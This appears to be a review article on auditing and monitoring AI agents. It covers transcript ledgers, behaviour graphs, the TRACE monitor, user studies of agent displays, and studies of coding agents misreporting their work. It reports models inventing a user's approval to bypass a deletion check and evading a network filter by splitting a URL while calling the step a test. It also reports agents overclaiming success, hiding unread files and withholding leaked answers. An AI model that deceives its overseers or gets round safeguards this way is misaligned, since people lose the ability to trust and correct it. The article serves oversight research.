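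Nagarajan and colleagues then wrote three types of rule. A *single-action* rule forbids one action, such as completing a purchase. A *reworded* rule forbids the same action in plain language, without naming the software tools. A *combined* rule depends on several facts, such as whether a recipient's address appeared in the user's messages or whether payments totaled more than $100. The telephone company has no combined rules, so there are eight sets of rules.

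Scripts labeled the transcripts by checking the results of tool calls. For instance, if a purchase tool reported success, the agent had broken the rule against purchases. The labels therefore don't depend on a model's judgment, but the rules cover only what a script can check.

The reader gives each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 10. AUC (called AUROC in the COVERAGE-TRACE tests) is the probability that a rule-breaking transcript scores higher than a rule-abiding one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two rule-breaking transcripts score 8 and 3, and two rule-abiding ones score 5 and 1. The rule-breaking transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

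The table shows the average AUC for each set with prose ledgers. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, was both the writer and the main reader. The last column shows results for a larger version of Gemma.

| Transcripts | Rules | 12B model reading ledgers | 12B model reading transcripts | 31B model reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Single-action | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.923 |
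| SHADE-Arena | Reworded | 0.891 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| SHADE-Arena | Combined | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| Airline and shop | Single-action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 0.929 |
| Airline and shop | Reworded | 0.920 | 0.769 | 0.829 |
| Airline and shop | Combined | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| Telephone company | Single-action | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.992 |
| Telephone company | Reworded | 0.966 | 0.816 | 0.969 |

The 12B model did at least as well with ledgers as with transcripts on all eight sets. The advantage of ledgers was statistically clear on four of them: SHADE-Arena's combined rules, the simpler sets for the airline and the shop, and the reworded rules for the telephone company.

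### Why a shorter record can work better

The 12B model did better with less information partly because it had trouble matching a plainly worded rule to a long technical log. When the rules for the telephone company no longer named the tools, the model's AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.816 with transcripts but hardly changed with ledgers. In another test, Nagarajan and colleagues had the model list the relevant actions in a transcript before deciding. Once they excluded answers that ran out of space, the two methods no longer differed significantly. A ledger seems to help mainly because its writer has already picked out the actions, so the model doesn't have to do it again for each rule.

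The researchers also checked whether the reader was applying the rule or just reacting to suspicious behaviour in general. They made small edits that reversed the right answer, such as moving a spending limit from one cent below the largest purchase to one cent above it. The 12B model got both versions right for 88% of pairs when reading ledgers and 60% when reading transcripts.

Even so, many violations went undetected. On SHADE-Arena's combined rules, with thresholds set to keep false alarms to about 10%, the 12B model caught 60% of violations with ledgers and only 6% with transcripts. The 31B model caught 45% with transcripts. Most of the ledgers' advantage on these rules came from the one that forbids emailing anyone the user hasn't mentioned.

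The savings are easier to establish. Writing a ledger for a SHADE-Arena transcript takes about 31,900 tokens, because the writer has to read the whole transcript. Each check then takes about 2,100 tokens, compared with 30,100 for rereading. A ledger is cheaper once:

number of checks > cost of writing ÷ (cost of rereading − cost of reading the ledger)

Here the right-hand side is 31,900 ÷ 28,000, or 1.1, so the ledger saves tokens from the second check onward. Eight checks take 48,800 tokens with a ledger, about a fifth of the 240,400 needed for rereading. The saving was only 30% for five checks on the telephone company's short transcripts. It disappeared when the researchers put ten rules for a set of calendar transcripts into a single request, because the model then had to read each transcript only once. Ledgers are therefore most useful when rules arrive one at a time.

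### Prose and forms

Nagarajan and colleagues tried two formats. One is a form with seven sections, including the user's request, the agent's actions and the user's explicit constraints. The other is a chronological prose account of every action, with its targets, amounts and outcome. To see what each format kept, the researchers examined 611 successful actions in SHADE-Arena that involved a recipient, an amount or a file.

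| Ledger | Actions recorded with their recipient, amount or file |
|---|---|
| Form | 30% |
| Form, after training the writer on a stronger model's ledgers | 57% |
| Prose | 71% |

Most of the losses came from merging repeated actions into a count, as when the ten purchases became one line without amounts. This also happened in prose ledgers, but less often. On SHADE-Arena's combined rules, prose ledgers scored 0.777 and forms 0.705. The two formats did not clearly differ on single-action rules, and forms did slightly better on the combined rules for the airline and shop.

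Ordinary summaries did much worse than either format. The researchers asked the same writer for a concise factual summary of what the user wanted and what the agent did. These summaries scored 0.743 on SHADE-Arena's single-action rules, compared with 0.865 for forms and 0.882 for prose ledgers. Length explains some of the gap, since the summaries were limited to about 1,200 tokens and prose ledgers cut off at 1,600 tokens scored 0.818. The rest may come from the instruction to cover every action, so an organization that wants a record for auditing should ask for one that does this.

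A simple script can sometimes replace the writer, but not when a rule depends on what the user said. The researchers tested a script that lists each tool call with any addresses, amounts and file names. It scored 0.963 on single-action rules for the airline and shop, ahead of every model, although in half of those transcripts it had details of the calls that the models did not see. On the SHADE-Arena rule against emailing people the user hasn't mentioned, it scored 0.480, no better than guessing, because the list contains nothing the user said.

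### Records without verdicts

The writer has to leave out verdicts, because a reader might copy one that the writer reached before the rule existed. The untrained writer almost always complied. But the writers that Nagarajan and colleagues trained on ledgers from Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to mark individual actions as authorized or unauthorized. The researchers had filtered overall verdicts out of the training examples but left these smaller judgments in.

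One of the resulting ledgers describes an agent preparing for a team meeting. The agent added a contact called Tess Submission, then emailed the team and this contact an update that contained secret access keys. The ledger marks the use of the keys as unauthorized but the new contact as authorized. It also notes that the user's request does not appear in the transcript, so the writer had no basis for claiming that the user had authorized anything. An auditor who trusted the label might investigate the keys without checking who the new contact was.

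Such judgments can still contain useful information. When the researchers removed them from ledgers of agents operating computers, the AUC for detecting sabotage fell slightly, from 0.788 to 0.764. But the question in that test was always the same. Whether an action was authorized depends on the policy, so a label that was correct last year could be wrong under this year's policy.

### What the ledgers missed

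In the duplicate-records case, an auditor might later apply any of these rules, each of which depends on a different part of the ledger:

| Later rule | What the ledger must include |
|---|---|
| Don't delete more than 100 rows in one run | The deletion and the number of rows |
| Don't put customer data in report files | What the agent wrote in the report |
| Don't delete rows without the user's approval | What the user said, and who deleted the rows |

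The ledgers worked well for rules like the first one. They worked much less well when the evidence was in the contents of a file or message, or when the reader had to know who had acted.

Nagarajan and colleagues studied 159 transcripts of agents operating a computer. In some of them, the agent carried out sabotage. The 12B model detected it with an AUC of 0.896 when it read the transcripts and 0.770 when it read prose ledgers. The problem was with file contents and command outputs, which made up most of each transcript and often contained the evidence.

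The researchers examined 20 attacks that the model had caught in the transcript but missed in a form ledger. In eight, the ledger omitted the evidence, such as a falsified salary or a shortcut that secretly copied documents to a hidden folder. In six, the model overlooked evidence that the ledger contained. One of those ledgers recorded a hidden file with an employee's Social Security number and address. The other six were mixed or unclear. Better-written ledgers would therefore prevent only some of these misses.

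The ledger reader also had trouble with violations involving messages. The researchers tested two rules that require judgment, one against sending a person's private information to anyone else and one against transactions or data sharing the user hadn't requested. The ledger reader averaged 0.559, barely better than guessing, while the same model scored 0.685 with transcripts. On the privacy rule, the ledger reader gave 36 of the 43 violations the lowest possible suspicion score. A ledger might record that the agent emailed a clinic but not that it attached patients' charts. For these rules, the harm depends on what the message contained, so a ledger can list every action and still omit the most important fact.

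A ledger that doesn't record who acted can lead to a false accusation. One rule for the telephone company forbids the agent to turn on international roaming, but customers can change the setting themselves. In 14 transcripts where the agent had obeyed this rule, the prose ledger mentioned the customer's change without saying who made it. The reader blamed the agent in 12 of them, and in all 14 when the rule was in plain language. It made the same mistake in at most one of the other 247 transcripts where the agent obeyed the rule. The 31B model made no such errors when it read the transcripts. In the duplicate-records case, a line that read only "Deletion of 412 rows" would make the agent appear responsible for any rows the user had deleted by hand.

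The ledgers may also omit permissions. The instructions for a prose ledger call for every action but not the user's request, although several of the rules depend on that request. The form has a section for the user's constraints, but the trained writers filled it in for at most four of 100 SHADE-Arena ledgers. An instruction such as "ask before deleting" could therefore be missing from an audit record, much as it can be lost during compaction.

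It is harder to tell how well ledgers preserve causes, because none of the rules requires the writer to record why an agent did something. A prose ledger lists actions and outcomes in order, so it would probably show that a test failed, that the agent changed its filter and that it then deleted 412 rows. An investigator might guess that the failed test prompted the change, but couldn't tell from the order of events alone whether the agent had already planned it.

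Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that future ledgers include the user's request, the contents of messages and the person or agent responsible for each action. They also recommend that a person read the original transcript before making any serious decision, since a ledger with no sign of a violation doesn't prove that the agent complied. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the ledger's writer.

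### Giving the reader the full log as well

Giving the reader both the ledger and the full log of the agent's actions raised AUC from 0.770 to 0.878 on computer use, but it made the 12B model less accurate on other tests. Its AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.789 on the reworded rules for the airline and shop, and from 0.777 to 0.691 on SHADE-Arena's combined rules. Putting the log before the ledger made these drops smaller but did not eliminate them.

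The combination also loses most of the savings in reading, because the reader has to process the long log for every rule. An organization with many stored transcripts may find it more practical to use ledgers for rules about recorded actions and reread the transcripts when a rule concerns what a file or message contained. Two other research groups have looked for better ways to keep the source available to the reader.

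### A graph that leads back to the source

Sun and colleagues rearrange a transcript instead of rewriting it. Their Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph keeps the original wording and groups related passages that may be far apart. Ordinary software builds the graph without using a language model:

1. It splits the transcript into pieces of evidence, such as a paragraph from the agent or a tool call with its result. Each piece keeps an identifier and its position in the transcript.
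2. It combines the pieces into *behaviours*, each of which brings together what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported.
3. It groups the behaviours by task and links the tasks, for example when one refers to another.
4. It passes the result to a *monitor*, a language model that looks for decisions the user should check.

The method also works on program code. In code, a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result, and the links show which parts of the program call one another or exchange data.

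In the duplicate-records case, the graph could put the user's request, the deletion and the agent's final report side by side, even if thousands of tokens separate them in the transcript. A monitor could then compare the request with what the agent did, and use the identifiers to check both against the transcript.

The graph leaves out system messages at the start of a transcript and any user message that the software can't connect to a behaviour, so it could omit a company policy or an isolated instruction such as "ask before deleting". The links between tasks in a transcript show only their order and explicit references, so the monitor still has to work out what caused what.

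### Three tests of a monitor

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to find out whether monitors notice important decisions in software projects. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

| Test | What the monitor has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Choices in the code that the written requirements don't settle, because the researchers deleted four or five of the requirements | How to score unanswered questions, which could reverse a ranking of models |
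| SilentSwap | Five places where the code contradicts the requirements but still passes the project's tests | Accepting answers with a similar meaning when the requirements call for an exact match |
| FeedbackTrace | A decision in a real coding session that the user later objected to | Deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep |

SilentSwap directly tests whether "the final tests passed" can hide a problem. For each change, it includes an extra test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered code, while the project's own tests passed on both. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor receives only the part of the session before the user's objection, so it has to identify the decision the user objected to without the objection itself.

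Eight models acted as monitors. The table gives their average scores, from 0 to 1, with the ordinary source and with the graph. Each row uses different scoring rules, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Locating the evidence: ordinary source | Locating the evidence: graph | Explaining the decision: ordinary source | Explaining the decision: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.389 | 0.484 | 0.348 | 0.404 |
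| SilentSwap | 0.405 | 0.558 | 0.413 | 0.439 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.505 | 0.564 | 0.421 | 0.469 |

The graph helped all eight models locate the evidence on all three tests. It helped less with their explanations, especially on SilentSwap, where models got much better at finding the altered code but only slightly better at describing how its behaviour had changed. The two LLM judges that graded the explanations sometimes disagreed about whether the graph had helped a particular model.

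Three of the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the FeedbackTrace examples with the shortest sessions and 42% of those with the longest. The graph raised the share for the longest sessions to 53%.

Sun and colleagues examined the cases in which these three monitors, working with the graph, failed to fully identify the decision in FeedbackTrace. By one judge's count, each model failed on 55 to 59 of the 100 examples. The monitor's input contained the complete evidence in every one of these cases, so an overseer can't solve this problem by keeping more of the source, as they could if the ledger were incomplete.

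Monitors can also report too much. In another test, half of the sessions contained a decision worth reporting and half did not. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the sessions that contained such a decision, but also in 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 raised far fewer false alarms (16%), but it caught only 54% of the real cases. Both models caught more real cases and raised fewer false alarms with the graph than without it, but neither would reliably show a user which sessions to read.

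### Adding reviews to a coding agent

Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave the agent five research tasks based on publicly documented problems. Codex did each task once with the review system and once without it.

In one task, Codex had to compare a new search method with saved results from an old one. A permission error stopped the program from running several problems in parallel, so Codex ran them one after another. This changed how the program generated random numbers, so the comparison was no longer like for like. Without the review system, Codex reported that it had switched to running the problems in sequence and had used the same random seed. Both statements were true, but Codex did not mention that the switch had altered the randomization. With the review system, Codex noticed this effect, told the user, corrected the program and reran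 the comparison, in which the new method still performed better.

In another task, Codex reported that a check of an outside service had passed, but the program had reused a saved response and never contacted the service. With the review system, Codex found this in the records and told the user that nobody had yet verified the connection.

These examples show how an accurate report can leave out a cause or its effect. They don't show how much the graph contributed, because the review system also prompted Codex to stop and check its work at set points and gave it lists of questions to ask. Each task had only one run of each kind, so some differences could be due to chance.

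### Sparse, delayed and combined evidence

Why do monitors overlook evidence that is in front of them? Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe three patterns that make long transcripts hard to judge. The duplicate-records case contains all of them:

- Evidence is *sparse* when only a few steps out of many matter. "Ask before deleting" might be three words in a transcript of 100,000 tokens.
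- Evidence is *delayed* when an early event becomes important only much later. The user's instruction had no visible effect until the agent was ready to delete something.
- Evidence is *combined* when each step looks harmless by itself. Changing a filter is routine and so is deleting the rows it matches, but together these steps removed real customers.

The same patterns help explain the results for ledgers. A single suspicious line in a long command output is sparse evidence, and the writer may not recognize its importance. The ten purchases that the writer merged into one line are combined evidence, because only their total could break a spending limit. Ledgers have one advantage with delayed evidence, because the writer sees the whole run before deciding what to record.

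TRACE, the monitoring system that Hong and colleagues built, also waits until the end. A *compressor* model reads the entire transcript and condenses it into a small block of numbers, called S below. A *reader* model then judges the transcript with this block attached:

S = compressor(transcript)

probability that the run is unsafe = reader(transcript, S)

In TRACE, the full transcript remains the reader's main input, and S is meant to direct the reader's attention to the important parts. A system that relied on a summary would give the reader only S. Training adjusts the compressor and the reader's final step together, using transcripts labeled safe or unsafe, either by people or in existing datasets.

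With Qwen3 8B as the underlying model, TRACE correctly classified 91.6% of the records in ASSEBench, a test of agent safety. The same model scored 80.2% after conventional training. MAGE, a rival method that updates a short written memory during the run, scored 83.1%. MAGE has to select what to keep before later steps show what was important, a weakness it shares with compaction. On R-Judge, where records average only two or three turns, TRACE and MAGE scored almost the same, at 93.4% and 92.6%.

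Hong and colleagues also tested documents of different lengths, the longest over 8,000 words. As the documents grew longer, TRACE's score fell from about 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. But the researchers had sorted the paragraphs so that the most relevant came first, and real transcripts aren't sorted that way.

The reader depends heavily on the compressed block. When the researchers replaced the trained tokens that produce it with random ones, accuracy on ASSEBench fell from 91.6% to 70.8%. Training may also explain why TRACE benefits from having two versions of a run, while the ledger reader often did worse with both. TRACE learns from labeled examples how to use them together, but the ledger reader had no such training.

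That training also limits TRACE to judging whether a run is unsafe according to the labels it learned from. To check a new company rule, an organization would probably need new examples and another round of training, while a ledger reader needs only the text of the rule. And since S consists of numbers, an investigator can't read it to find out why TRACE flagged a run and would have to look in the transcript instead.

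## People checking an agent's work from its own account

Other models do most of the reading of ledgers and behaviour graphs. A person who gives an agent a task is more likely to read the agent's own account before deciding whether to accept the work. They can decide wrongly because the account is false or incomplete, or because they overlook a problem it shows. Ratings of summaries, such as those Anthropic collected for its monitoring system, don't measure whether a reader would make the right decision.

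Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser. It shows the user:

- a plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take
- a description of each action
- a summary of each group of actions
- screenshots, which the user can open from the matching action
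- a final answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it

Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

### Errors that users missed

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, save all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again, but the result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

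The pizza error happened when a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant needed to look at the cart, because the log itself was wrong and a better summary of it wouldn't have helped.

In the aquarium task, the agent had to make assumptions that affected the answer. In six cases it couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants realized this. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

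Many participants focused on the final answer, and some looked at the record only if the answer seemed odd. They had good reason, since they found the full record long and repetitive. But checking only odd answers can't catch a wrong answer that looks plausible. Some participants also saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

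### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The last column shows how each might present the duplicate-records case.

| Design | What it shows | Duplicate-records case |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | Run test → widen filter → delete rows → run final tests |
| Citations | A short explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots | "The agent deleted 412 rows and the final tests passed," with a link for each claim |
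| Specification | The task's requirements, ticked if the agent met them, and the assumptions it made | Requirement not met: ask before deleting. Assumption: every row that matches the wider filter is a duplicate |

Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. They could also choose "insufficient information", which counted as correct when the researchers considered it a fair verdict. Each design had three tasks, two of them with wrong answers, and the full record was always available. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

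| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification, but the comparison is weak because each design had its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. People also went back to the full record more often with the specification (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), and some of its advantage may have come from that extra checking.

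Participants disagreed about which design they preferred. One found that the specification left the context "very torn apart". Another ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

### How a reasonable process can mislead

Six participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar. Another believed the answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

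A sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out properly. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent didn't scroll down to the recipes in the appetizer section. A flowchart with the step "look through the appetizers" would seem equally sensible either way. In the duplicate-records case, a careful engineer might also change a filter after a failed test, so the flowchart above would probably reassure a manager. But the flowchart doesn't show that the new filter matched real customers or that the user had asked the agent to check first.

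Participants also used the agent's account of its process to find mistakes. One task depended on what parents had written in reviews, and a participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A summary of the process can therefore show that the agent skipped a step, but it is much less likely to show that the agent did a step badly.

The presence of evidence alone could also persuade people. A participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the display "shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". When several screenshots supported one claim, some people didn't open them all. Links to the source make checking easier, but the reader still has to follow them and notice what is wrong. AI monitors given such links also had difficulty doing this.

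### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new display that combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption brought up the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7.

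Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as *Hedges' g*, which compares the gap between two averages with the typical spread of individual results:

g = correction × (average with new display − average with ordinary display) ÷ standard deviation

The correction is slightly below 1 because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For example, when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 with the ordinary display and 4.82 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 1.34, so the difference of 1.18 is 0.88 standard deviations. Multiplying by a correction of 0.96 gives a g of about 0.85. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

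| Measure | Ordinary display | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken, when people recognized a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, when people accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The time saving in the table applies only to errors that people found. Across all tasks, the new display saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

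The small gain in accuracy, from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37, came from judgments of right answers. People sometimes rejected right answers with the ordinary display but never with the new one. The published averages imply that they recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors, and they were more confident with it about the 11 they missed.

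A study this small can't measure these effects precisely. The confidence intervals range from a large time saving to a slight slowdown, and from a medium loss of accuracy to a large gain. Only the interval for participants' confidence excludes zero, and only by 0.01. That comparison also treats 22 judgments as independent, although they came from at most 12 people, so one unusually confident person could have affected several of them. The result is a good reason to test such displays on more people before relying on them. The mistakes in the first study need less statistical support, since one participant is enough to show that someone can believe a false log entry.

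All the participants worked for a technology company, and they could use the web to redo a task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so ordinary users might miss more.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They prepared the displays by hand and deliberately followed the agent's record, even where it was wrong. If the agent recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. In the duplicate-records case, an agent that wrongly recorded the user's approval would get a green tick beside "ask before deleting".

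Agents sometimes invent approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a destructive operation that required the user's explicit permission. Fable 5.1 got past the check by inventing a quotation from the user, "Bypass limit for deletes please". Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. Still, a tick for permission should link to the user's own message rather than the agent's account of it.

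### How often agents misreport their work

Anthropic also used a classifier to search Mythos 5.1's training episodes for cases in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks shared with earlier models, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier flagged only clear-cut cases, so these figures leave out exaggerations and unsupported claims.

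*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the messages and tool results that came before each one. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. At least one false or unsupported claim appeared in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those contained more than one. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied a much narrower standard to the same collection, counting only severe overselling, which it found in 1.8% of sessions.

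| Measurement | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training episodes | A report that clearly contradicts the model's actions | 0.18% |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, real sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, real reports | Any false or unsupported claim | 37% |

The rates also come from different models and tasks, so the standard doesn't explain the whole range. But a rate of 0.18% doesn't mean an organization can trust every sentence in the other 99.82% of reports.

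To see what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues examined 339 other claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfinished. As in the duplicate-records case, the tests that passed didn't cover the problem.

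Another 7% of the claims gave a cause that the evidence didn't establish. In one case, an audio player was silent, and an assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component produced no audio. A developer who believed it could have spent hours repairing the wrong part. Unsupported causes may be more common than 7% suggests, because the sample includes only claims that a user found reason to question.

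Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares a report's claims with the full record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model, GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Like other checks of faithfulness, the detector isn't designed to find omissions.

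### What agents leave out of their reports

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured omissions as well as false claims. The study gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Each set of files fit in the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. Software then checked which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file.

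In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. An LLM judge sorted the reports from these incomplete reviews into three groups:

| What the agent reported | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| It had reviewed everything (false) | 53% | 58% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27% | 42% |
| It had not read everything | 20% | 77% |

Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, but their reports were the safest to rely on because a reader would know that someone still had to check the rest. The middle group's reports included no such warning.

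Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. In a further test with six of the models, agents covered more files when they were made to delegate parts of the review. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents didn't disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model.

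An agent's reports of failure may be more reliable than its reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion contradicted the record. An overseer with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

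Whether a model discloses a failure also depends on the model and what it is asked. For a system card published in June 2026, Anthropic asked its models to summarize transcripts of coding work with obvious problems, such as failing tests. It chose cases in which another model had misled the user. Many earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 omitted them much less often.

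Mythos 5 did worse when the problem was its own access to information it wasn't supposed to have. In another test, Anthropic made it easy for models to come across leaked answers. Even when told to report any leak it saw, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it saw one. All the Claude models were less likely to mention using leaked information when the instructions called this "cheating", but they nearly always admitted it when asked directly in a follow-up message. A manager reviewing the duplicate-records run might likewise learn more by asking "Did you get permission before deleting anything?" than by asking for a summary, although the transcript would be better evidence than either answer.

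### Summaries of a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and some AI companies show users a summary of it instead of the full text. An overseer might read this summary to learn why an agent did something. None of the measurements above compares such a summary with the full reasoning, so they don't show how often it leaves out a doubt, a warning or a decision to ignore a rule.

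The closest measure is a score for "unfaithful thinking" in Anthropic's September system card. In simulated scenarios, a judge model rates whether the reasoning contains anything important that would surprise someone who had read only the text meant for the user. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The score measures how well the model's visible answers reflect its reasoning, but a summary of the reasoning could reflect it better or worse than those answers do.

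A case in the June system card shows what a reader of an agent's final report can miss. Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent on a project whose history contained the finished solution. In its reasoning, it acknowledged the solution and decided to match it. It then reported a clean result without mentioning the solution or the project's history. The task didn't forbid looking at the solution, but anyone using the result to judge the model's ability would have needed to know that the model had seen it.

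Even an agent's full reasoning may not be enough to check its work. In another case, Anthropic had forbidden Mythos 5 to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. In its reasoning, the model described its next step as a test of whether the network was reachable. It then ran a command that split the web address into fragments so that the filter wouldn't recognize it. An accurate summary of that reasoning would have described a harmless connection test, and only the command showed that the model was evading the filter.
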